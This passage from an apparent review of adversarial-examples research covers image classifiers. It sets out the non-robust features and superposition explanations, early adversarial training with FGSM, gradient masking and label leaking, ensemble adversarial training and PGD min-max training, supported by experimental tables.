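4. Label the altered image with that new class, so that to a person it looks like a mislabelled dog.
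5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
6. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random, the new network's accuracy on the final test was 63.3%. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original data reached 95.3%. If the adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the original classifier, the new network should have learned nothing useful for this test.

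In a second version, every image of a given class received the same new label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". The visible content then predicted the new labels perfectly during training, but a network that relied on it would call every dog in the test set a cat. The network trained this way still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. On Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with fixed ones.

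*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a published comment on the experiment, suggested that the new network might merely copy the original classifier, as in distillation, where one network learns from another's outputs. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the results hold when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot be copying weights. The original network could pass on only features, as their hypothesis requires.

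They also used the experiment to explain transfer, training five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these images, as measured by accuracy on the ordinary test set, were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits the idea that transfer occurs because networks learn the same fragile features, although five designs are a small sample.

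Their explanation shares much with the linear account. In their framework, a classifier is a weighted sum of features, and an attack changes features that have weight in that sum. Networks share adversarial directions because they learn similar features. But a highly nonlinear network that relied on the same features would be just as fragile, so the framework does not attribute the fragility to linear units.

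A single feature that varies very little can have the same effect as thousands of weak ones. Suppose feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A classifier that uses only A has an error rate of 16%, while one that uses only B makes less than one error in a million. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the most accurate classifier is linear and gives B 250 times as much weight as A. Its boundary is about 0.1 from the average input of each class, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only A. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this problem and traced the classifier's fragility to a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one that suits the data. The boundary tilts much as it does in Tanay and Griffin's experiments,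 but here overfitting does not cause the tilt.

### Adversarial examples designed not to transfer

Ordinary attacks seem to use shared features, but Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can avoid them. He trained a CIFAR-10 network to attack and ten others with the same design but different random starting weights. His attack then minimised

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

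Here f is the network under attack, t is the wrong class the attacker wants, the fᵢ are the ten other networks and y is the correct class. The attacker searches for an image that f classifies as t but the other ten networks still classify correctly.

Nakkiran tested the results on a newly trained network that he had not used in the attack. He also repeated the relabelling experiment, assigning every altered image the next class in the list.

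| Attack | Fools the network under attack | Fools a new network | Trained on relabelled images: gives the true class | Trained on relabelled images: gives the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attack fooled the chosen network almost as often as PGD did, but hardly ever fooled a new one. A network trained on the resulting images learned from their visible content but learned almost nothing from the adversarial changes. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network therefore has errors of its own close to nearly every image, in addition to those it shares with other networks. This supports part of the 2013 explanation, but it does not show that the errors lie in tiny pockets, because a network could also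 have broad error regions that others lack.

He also built a task with no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are flipped. A linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the flipped ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of just 0.01. It was still robust after one pass through the training data, before it had memorised the wrong labels, so overfitting causes the fragility in this example.

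Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed non-robust features cause every adversarial example. They added that a new network could learn nothing from the examples that did not transfer, which strengthens the link between transfer and shared features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes a similar distinction, calling examples that do not directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

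Researchers also disagree about the definition of a non-robust feature. Nakkiran considers it empty because, for any robust feature, we can invent a fragile one that takes the same values on all the data and differs only elsewhere. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their formal definition allows such artificial features, but argue that their experiments rule these features out, because a network trained on them would not have generalised to the test images.

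*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that the fragile features respond to small patterns that usually occur within larger, recognisable ones, and not only to statistical accidents of a dataset. It also reports that adversarial examples made for robust classifiers transfer better than those made for ordinary ones.

### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis trace adversarial examples to the way networks store features. A layer with 20 units can store only 20 features if their directions are all at right angles. It can store more if the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works well as long as most features are absent from any given image, because the few that are present interfere with each other only a little.

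An attacker can make these small overlaps add up. Suppose that a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and that a nonlinear threshold makes the network ignore any signal below 0.3. An ordinary image that fully activates two of the others adds 0.2 to the target, which the network ignores. An attacker who activates all 50 by 0.1 each adds 0.5, which crosses the threshold that blocks ordinary interference, even though the attacker's activations have half the L2 length of the ordinary ones. The calculation has the same form as the weighted sum in the linearity explanation, but the small contributions come from features inside the network instead of from pixels.

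Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 input features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Training produces more superposition when features are rarely active, so they trained 30 networks with different levels of feature activity and attacked each with changes a tenth as long as the average input. The attacks generally did more damage to networks with more superposition, except for a dip in vulnerability where the network stored features in pairs with opposite directions.

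They then trained similar networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. This reduced superposition, and features overlapped about twice as much on average in an ordinary network as in a robust one. But many robust networks resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too. Vulnerability here means a larger reconstruction error under attack, not a wrong label.

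Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the superposition in a ResNet-18, so their evidence from real networks shows only how superposition varies with robustness, not what happens to robustness when superposition is changed. They compared ImageNet versions of the network that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders were more accurate on the more robust networks, which suggests that these networks contain less superposition.

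They could think of no other explanation for this result, but the work of Ilyas and colleagues suggests a different explanation for the robustness itself. Adversarial training may make a network discard fragile features. The network would then be more robust because it no longer uses those features, whether or not the remaining ones overlap less. Superposition would also fall, because the network would have fewer features to store.

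Gorton and Lewis also counted active features in the ResNet-18. In the last group of layers, clean images activated 126 on average and PGD examples 351, as expected if attacks exploit many overlaps at once. FGSM examples activated only 128, so not all gradient-based attacks cause a large increase.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends the work to vision transformers, a type of image network. It concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary, because an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change. It also finds that a network's arrangement of features depends on how they correlate and how rarely they occur. This could explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on the same data might develop similar overlaps between features.

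Any such similarity would have to be in the overlaps, because different networks do not seem to store features in the same coordinates. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks that change an image's pixels with attacks that directly change a network's internal activity. The pixel attacks transferred between image classifiers. The internal attacks fooled the network they were made for but almost never transferred, except occasionally in the first layer, where the networks' representations may have diverged less.

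## The first adversarial training recipes and the hypotheses behind them

The 2013 and 2014 papers each explained adversarial examples and proposed broadly the same defence, which was to generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network their correct labels. But the two explanations lead to different expectations about how well this should work and how carefully the examples must be generated.

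### What each explanation predicts

If errors lie in scattered pockets, training on an adversarial example repairs one pocket near one training image and leaves the rest. Test images would benefit very little, because they are near different pockets. In the extreme case of the classifier that mislabels every rational number, we could correct its answer on a million rational numbers and there would still be an error arbitrarily close to every input.

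If errors come from a steep, nearly linear response, adversarial training should help much more. The gradient hardly changes over a short distance, so the network can reduce the loss at the end of a gradient step only by reducing its slope, which also protects it against other small changes to the same image. Examples made with a single gradient step, which takes little computation, should be enough. The protection should extend to test images because the same directions of change cause errors on them.

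Both explanations predict that training on images with random noise added will achieve little, because noise rarely moves an image into a tiny pocket or far along the gradient. If noise training fails, we therefore learn nothing about which explanation is right.

The prediction for pockets also assumes that training corrects errors one at a time. But every weight affects the output for many images, so correcting one error may correct others. Szegedy and colleagues hoped for such a broader benefit. Because their adversarial examples often fooled other networks too, they thought training on such examples might improve generalisation.

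### The 2013 pool of adversarial examples

Developers of image classifiers already trained on deformed copies of their images. Szegedy and colleagues considered this inefficient, because the deformed copies of an image are highly correlated and come from the same distribution throughout training, whatever the network has already learned. Their alternative was to search for adversarial examples, which they compared to hard-negative mining, a technique from object detection. In hard-negative mining, the developer finds training examples to which the model wrongly gives a low probability, then trains it again with more emphasis on them. Searching for adversarial examples goes further by creating hard examples that the training set does not contain.

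Szegedy et al. tested adversarial training on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the original training set and continually replaced a random part of the pool with new examples made by the L-BFGS search. The network's test error fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully tuned dropout.

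Szegedy and colleagues saw no improvement without adversarial examples for the hidden layers, which fits poorly with the idea of repairing pockets in input space. They kept a separate pool of examples for each layer. For a hidden layer, they altered the layer's output rather than the image and trained all the layers above it on the result. The examples for higher layers seemed much more useful than those for the input.

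The improvement over dropout was also small, around ten fewer errors on the 10,000 test digits, and Szegedy and colleagues called their results preliminary. They reported only the error on clean digits and did not attack the trained network again, so the experiment tested whether adversarial examples could improve ordinary accuracy but left their value as a defence unknown.

Computing time was the main obstacle to larger experiments. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports how long the L-BFGS search and FGSM took on a laptop. On a fully connected MNIST network, the search took more than two seconds per image and FGSM took 10 milliseconds. Generating one adversarial example for each of the 60,000 training digits would therefore take over 33 hours with the search and 10 minutes with FGSM. On a CIFAR-10 network, the search took more than 50 seconds per image. The 50,000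 training images would take about 29 days at that rate, compared with two and a half hours for FGSM.

Generating the adversarial examples once would not be enough, because the network changes with every training step and gradually stops misclassifying old examples. The pool was a compromise that reused each example for a while before replacing it.

### Training on one-step examples

FGSM, which needs only one gradient per image, made it practical to create new examples at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to minimise

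α ℓ(x) + (1 − α) ℓ(x + ε sign(∇ℓ(x)))

where ℓ is the loss for the correct label. They set α to 0.5, which gives the clean image and its adversarial copy equal weight. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value.

The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent holds the perturbation fixed and does not account for how the attack will change when the weights do. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried attacks that avoid this problem, such as adding the scaled gradient itself, but training on them improved clean accuracy much less.

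Goodfellow and colleagues also disagreed with the 2013 paper about whether to perturb the image or the hidden layers. The 2013 network used sigmoid units, whose outputs cannot exceed 1. When units have unbounded outputs, their normal outputs can become so large that a hidden-layer perturbation of fixed size hardly matters. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this happen and concluded that it was usually better to perturb the image.

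### The logistic case

For logistic regression, we can write down exactly what this training does. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let ζ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ), known as the softplus function. The loss on a clean image is

ζ(−y(w·x + b))

As in the earlier calculation, FGSM lowers the score for the correct class, here y(w·x + b), by ε‖w‖₁. The loss on the adversarial image is therefore

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

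The 2014 paper gives the formula as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which is correct when y is +1 but wrong when y is −1, where the attack would help the classifier. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, traced the error to a missing label in the derivation and corrected the formula.

The result resembles L1 weight decay, which minimises

ζ(−y(w·x + b)) + λ‖w‖₁

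where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The difference is that adversarial training puts the sum of the absolute weights inside the softplus function. L1 weight decay always pushes this sum down with the same force, λ. In adversarial training, the force is ε times the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class after the attack.

In the earlier example, with 784 weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the attack lowers the score for the correct class by 3.92. If the original score is 2, the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 87% after the attack, and the force is 0.087. If the original score is 10, that probability is 0.2%, and the force almost disappears. L1 weight decay with λ = 0.1 would apply a force of 0.1 in both cases, even though the second image is already safe from the attack.

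Goodfellow and colleagues argued that L1 weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do to a classifier with many classes, because no single change to the image lines up with every class's weights at once. When they applied L1 weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network, a coefficient of 0.0025 was strong enough to keep the training error above 5%, and weaker penalties did not improve test accuracy. By contrast, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25.

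Galloway and colleagues disputed the claim that the penalty disappears on its own. It does so only if the classifier can be confidently right after the attack, which requires a small ε. When they trained a logistic classifier on MNIST 3s and 7s with ε = 0.25, the penalty stayed active for most of training and drove nearly all the weights to zero. The classifier still reached about 96% accuracy on clean digits and 71% under FGSM, whereas the undefended 2014 classifier got only 1% right under the same attack. With very strong L1 weight decay, accuracy under FGSM reached 75%, so the failure of L1 weight decay on maxout networks does not carry over to the linear case.

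The few remaining weights left the classifier open to a different attack. Galloway and colleagues reduced its accuracy to chance by turning a small number of well-chosen pixels white, a change that an undefended classifier largely withstood. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* that L∞ adversarial training of linear models tends to produce sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero. Sparsity is sensible when an attacker can change every pixel a little, since each extra nonzero weight increases the attack's total effect, but it is a poor choice when the attacker can change a few pixels completely.

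For linear models with two classes, one-step examples therefore provably suffice, as predicted, at least within the L∞ budget. FGSM finds the worst permitted change, and Ribeiro and colleagues show that the resulting training problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor solution. In deep networks, FGSM can miss the worst change, and the training problem is not convex.

### A penalty on the slope

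For a deep network, the straight-line approximation used to derive FGSM gives

ℓ(x + ε sign(∇ℓ(x))) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

Training on FGSM examples is therefore roughly the same as training on clean images with a penalty on the slope. In the mixed objective of 2014, half the weight is on the clean image, so the penalty is also halved:

ℓ(x) + (ε/2)‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this equivalence for small ε. They also pointed out that Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun had proposed the L2 version of the penalty in 1991 to improve generalisation, calling it double backpropagation.

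The same approximation explains why noise is so much weaker. If each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the first-order change in the loss averages to zero. What remains is a second-order term,

(ε²/2) × (sum of the second derivatives of ℓ with respect to each pixel)

In the logistic example with an original score of 2, this term is about 0.001, while the slope penalty ε‖∇ℓ‖₁ is 0.47. Noise of the same size per pixel therefore adds hundreds of times less to the loss, so training on it does much less to change the network's weights.

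If the slope is what matters, penalising it should make a network robust without training on adversarial examples, as it did for Simon-Gabriel and colleagues against small perturbations on CIFAR-10. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested the penalty on ImageNet with a Swin Transformer, a modern type of image network. The table compares the network's accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with the penalty and when trained on PGD examples.

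| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Slope penalty on clean images | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD examples | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The network trained with the penalty was trained without adversarial examples, yet at the smaller budgets it was almost as robust as the adversarially trained network. Each training step also took only about 60% as long. The robustness is hard to explain if training has to find and repair individual pockets of adversarial examples. The gap in robustness between the two networks widens as ε grows, as we would expect if the linear approximation gets worse with distance.

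The penalty worked only in networks with smooth activation functions. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-50 with ReLU units, clean accuracy fell sharply and robust accuracy barely rose. After they replaced the ReLUs with GELUs, which are smooth, the penalty gave almost the same accuracy as training on PGD examples. They suggest that abrupt changes in a ReLU network's gradient explain why earlier researchers had found the penalty disappointing.

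### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues first applied the mixed objective to a maxout network that already used dropout. The network's test error on clean MNIST digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes per 10,000 digits.

They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and decided when to stop training by watching the error on adversarial validation images, which was still changing after the clean error had levelled off. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had a test error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, four runs gave 0.77% and a fifth gave 0.83%, averaging 0.782%. This was the best published result for networks that do not use the arrangement of the pixels, although it was statistically indistinguishable from the previous best of 0.79%.

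The effect on adversarial examples was much larger. The table shows the error rate under FGSM with ε = 0.25 and the average confidence in the wrong answers. The two noise controls used the same limit of ε per pixel.

| Training | Error under FGSM | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Each pixel moved up or down by ε at random | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Each pixel moved by a random amount up to ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
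| FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The fall in error from 89.4% to 17.9% is evidence against the view that adversarial training makes only isolated repairs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on adversarial examples made from training images but measured the error on those made from test images, so what the network learned carried over to digits it had never seen. Both explanations predict the results of the noise controls. Goodfellow and colleagues also described adversarial training as a search through the noisy copies of an image for those that are hardest to classify, which is similar to the hard-negative mining of 2013.

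After training, the network still gave its wrong answers an average probability of 81.4%. We might expect lower confidence in the remaining mistakes if training had flattened the network's response around every image.

### Cleaning the input and flattening the layers

In the same month, Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried to remove adversarial changes before they reached the classifier. They first assumed that the network's blind spots were small, so a little extra noise might push an adversarial image out of one. On a convolutional MNIST network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the input and hidden layers corrected just over a third of the adversarial errors. They concluded that the blind spots were "relatively large", which agrees with later evidence for broad error regions.

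Autoencoders did far better. Gu and Rigazio trained one to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and leave clean digits unchanged. Placing this autoencoder in front of four classifiers cut their error rates on adversarial test digits from nearly 100% to between 2% and 10%, even when it had been trained on adversarial examples made for a different classifier. A denoising autoencoder, trained to remove Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 rather than adversarial perturbations, cut the error rates to between 5% and 12%.

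But an autoencoder followed by a classifier is just a longer network, so an attacker can compute gradients through all of it. Gu and Rigazio did this with a faster version of the L-BFGS search. The table shows the average distortion the attack needed for each original classifier, the same classifier behind an autoencoder, and a version trained with a penalty described below.

| Classifier | Original | Behind an autoencoder | With the contractive penalty |
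|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Classifier built on an autoencoder's features | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional network | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

The combined networks were easier to fool than the classifiers alone, with attacks needing only about half the distortion. PixelDefend and other purifiers later ran into the same problem. Gu and Rigazio's result is compatible with both explanations. The autoencoder may have removed the known pockets and left others, or it may have removed the known harmful directions while the combined network's output still changed steeply in new ones. Gu and Rigazio suspected that the autoencoder had its own blind spots because it had learned to reconstruct images without regard to their classes. They concluded that the defence had to be part of the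 classifier's training.

Their second method was a contractive penalty, which discourages a network's output from changing when its input changes slightly. The ideal version would penalise the Jacobian of the whole network, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Because this was too expensive, they penalised the Jacobian of each layer separately:

loss + Σⱼ λⱼ ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖

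Here hⱼ is the output of layer j, λⱼ sets the strength of the penalty for that layer, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested a similar penalty in 2013, on each layer's Lipschitz bound. That would limit how much a layer can magnify a change anywhere, while the contractive penalty limits it only around the training images. Penalising each layer separately is stricter than necessary, because it also suppresses changes that a later layer would have removed.

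The contractive penalty raised the distortion needed to fool the network by 8% to 27%, and clean test error rose by up to half a percentage point. The attack still succeeded on every digit because it had no fixed limit on distortion. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, notes that Gu and Rigazio showed this robustness only against L-BFGS attacks and that many stronger attacks have appeared since.

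Gu and Rigazio also found that training on Gaussian noise helped a little. For the network with 200 units per layer, it raised the distortion needed to fool it from 0.087 to between 0.095 and 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the contractive penalty. This does not contradict the noise controls of 2014, because moving the boundary about 10% further away barely changes the error rate when the attack is allowed a perturbation large enough to reach well past it.

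### Testing with the attack used in training

The 2014 experiments supported the prediction that one-step examples, which take little compute to generate, would teach a network something that carries over to new images. They did not show that one-step examples are enough to make a deep network robust, because Goodfellow and colleagues tested the trained network only with FGSM examples.

FGSM can fail because the network is robust or because its gradients are masked. Training on FGSM examples rewards robustness and masking equally, because it evaluates the loss only at the clean image and at the end of one gradient step. Testing with FGSM evaluates the loss at the same points, so it cannot distinguish robustness from masking.

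One of the 2014 results suggests that FGSM was indeed missing errors. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the adversarial examples made for the original, undefended network, slightly more than the 17.9% for examples made with its own gradient. An attacker who knows a network's gradient should do at least as well as one who has to use another network's, so FGSM was not finding the worst changes. The true error rate within the budget was at least 19.6%, and the experiment gives no upper bound.

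FGSM was also an imprecise attack on undefended networks. To fool a network on 90% of images, it typically needed changes several times longer in L2 than those Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found with DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards a linear approximation of the decision boundary. On GoogLeNet, FGSM's changes were about 25 times longer. The L2 comparison is somewhat unfair because FGSM changes every pixel and aims to keep the L∞ norm small, but a test this coarse can easily miss errors close to the original image.

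Another possible flaw is that a network trained on FGSM examples might learn to infer the label from the perturbation, because FGSM uses the true label to compute it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) calls this label leaking and reports that it occurred on ImageNet. A check of the 2014 MNIST classifier found some label leaking, but far too little to explain the classifier's results.

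Adversarially trained networks could still fail against stronger attacks. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) describes an adversarially trained MNIST network, apparently trained on FGSM examples, that classified 94.9% of test digits correctly under FGSM with a budget of 0.2. Its accuracy was only 6.1% under PGD with 20 small steps.

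## When training on one-step examples fails, and what replaced it

One-step adversarial training assumes that the loss is nearly linear across the whole perturbation budget. If it is, a single gradient step ends close to the worst permitted change, and a network that classifies the resulting input correctly should withstand the other permitted changes too. Researchers who tried the method on larger networks and against stronger attacks found that the training itself could make the loss less linear.

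### One-step training on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet. In every batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions. Their main attack was a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely, y_LL:

x − ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y_LL))

They drew a new ε for each image, up to 16 brightness levels, because networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only at that value. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one under three attacks, with ε in brightness levels. Both networks were 77% to 79% accurate on clean images.

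| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step towards the least likely class | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
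| Many steps away from the true class | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Many steps away from the true class | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Training on one-step examples more than doubled accuracy under the one-step attack but gave almost no protection against attacks that take many small steps. Under the attack in the last two rows, the network trained on these examples did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every ε.

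When the budget ε grew from two levels to eight, the trained network's measured accuracy against the one-step attack rose from 73.5% to 74.5%. Robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, because the larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does. The one-step results alone therefore show that the attack missed errors within the larger budget.

Kurakin and colleagues also trained on many-step examples, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

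### Label leaking

A network trained with FGSM itself was more accurate on images that FGSM had altered than on clean ones. It correctly classified 76.6% of the clean images and between 86.2% and 88.7% of the altered images.

This was the label leaking mentioned earlier. Kurakin and colleagues believed that a single FGSM step is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to recognise it. In a linear classifier with two classes, for example, FGSM adds the same pattern to every image of one class and its negative to every image of the other, so the pattern alone reveals the class.

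The effect disappeared when the attack took many steps or did not use the true label. With the least-likely-class attack, for example, accuracy on altered images stayed between 72.0% and 73.4%, below the 77.3% on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advised against measuring robustness with FGSM.

Even with label leaking removed, many-step attacks still defeated the network in the table above, which had been trained on the least-likely-class attack.

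### How training can weaken the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the failure to gradient masking. With FGSM, training tries to reduce the loss at the end of one step:

ℓ(x + ε sign(∇ℓ(x)))

The network's weights determine both the loss at every point and which point the attack selects. A network can therefore reach a low training loss either by being robust or by having gradients that lead the attack to a harmless point.

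Suppose an image can change only along one line, to the left or right. The loss is 0.1 at the image, 3 at the left end of the allowed range and 0.1 at the right end.

1. At first, the loss rises slightly to the left of the image. The attack moves left, and the training loss is 3.
2. A robust solution would bring down the loss at the left end, which may require large changes to what the network has learned.
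3. Alternatively, the loss could tilt slightly in the immediate neighbourhood of the image, so that it rises to the right. FGSM ignores the size of the slope, so even a tiny tilt reverses the attack.
4. The attack now moves right, where the loss is 0.1. The training loss is as low as it would be for a robust network, but the change to the left still fools the classifier.

Gradient descent holds each perturbation fixed while it updates the weights, so it doesn't directly optimise for this outcome. But once the weights reach such a state, the training loss is low, and further training does little to move them out of it.

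Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin's group had trained on one-step examples. On 1,000 test images, the loss after a one-step attack was 19% of the loss after a many-step attack on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the network from Kurakin's group. The average cosine similarity between the two perturbations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

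The trained network's loss was also steeper at the images, with input gradients averaging 0.17 in length, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network. Under the straight-line approximation, one-step training should have acted as a penalty on the slope and reduced it.

An attacker did much better by avoiding the misleading gradients. The trained network misclassified 26.6% of examples made with its own gradient, but 36.3% of those made for an undefended Inception v4. The same discrepancy had appeared on a smaller scale in the MNIST experiment of 2014. Examples made with the trained network's gradient were also weaker against other networks. They caused 31.1% error on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples from an ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore made the attack itself less effective, as well as teaching the network to tolerate a familiar kind of perturbation.

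### Starting the attack from a random point

If the loss is distorted only close to the image, an attacker can move away from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues shifted every pixel up or down at random by half the budget, computed the gradient at the new point, and used the other half for an ordinary one-step attack. The combined attack still requires only one gradient.

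The random-start attack raised the error rate of the Inception v3 trained on one-step examples from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attacker more than one that followed the network's gradient. But on an ordinary Inception v3, two gradient steps produced more errors than the random start, 86.3% against 80.0%.

Training on this stronger attack did not fix the defence on MNIST. The trained network classified more than 90% of the random-start examples correctly, but its accuracy was only 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps.

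### Training on other networks' adversarial examples

Another solution, which Tramèr and colleagues called ensemble adversarial training, is to take some adversarial examples from networks that training does not change. In each batch, they made the examples with either the network being trained or one of several fixed, previously trained networks. The new network cannot make the fixed networks' examples easier by weakening its own gradients, so it has to learn to classify them.

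The table shows error rates on ImageNet with a budget of 16 brightness levels. For the last column, the researchers made adversarial examples by running several attacks on three networks not used in training, and took the highest error rate.

| Network | Training | Clean images | One-step attack, own gradient | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
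| Inception v3 | Own one-step examples | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Own one-step examples | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

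Ensemble training reduced errors on transferred examples and made the networks' gradients more informative. On Inception v3, the one-step attack reached 13% of the many-step attack's loss when training used two fixed networks and 18% when it used three, almost the same as for an ordinary network. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 ranked first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not access the defended networks.

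The success fits the evidence that networks share many of their adversarial directions. If each network had only its own pockets of error, training on examples from other networks would have helped little. But networks also have errors they do not share, as Nakkiran later showed, and training on other networks' examples does not remove these. An attacker who could compute the ensemble-trained network's gradients still fooled it about as often as before with random-start or many-step attacks.

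### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues started from a definition of what a robust network should achieve, and only then chose an attack. They looked for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label and δ is any change within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the defender's. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change can fool the network on that image, whatever method the attacker uses. FGSM training replaces this maximum with the loss at the end of one step, which is where gradient masking can enter.

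To approximate the maximum more closely, they used PGD from a random starting point, with seven steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. They then updated the weights using the final image and its correct label, without the clean image.

The search starts from a new random point each time an image comes up in training, so one search each time is enough.

As in FGSM training, the weight update treats the perturbation δ as fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this if δ is the true maximiser of the loss, because the gradient with respect to the weights at that point then gives a direction that reduces the maximum loss. This justification fails if the attack has stopped at a harmless point, which explains why a masked network can train for a long time without becoming more robust. Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, because ReLU units are not smooth and PGD finds only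 approximate maxima. In practice, the loss on PGD examples still fell steadily during training.

### Does PGD find the worst change?

A many-step search can still get stuck at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at all nearby points but lower than at some other point within the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no extreme outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the final losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

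The searches found different maxima, about as far apart as two random points within the budget, and the changes that led to them were almost perpendicular. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. An image therefore has many harmful changes that are about equally bad, and a defender who trains on one of them at a time does not have to find the single worst.

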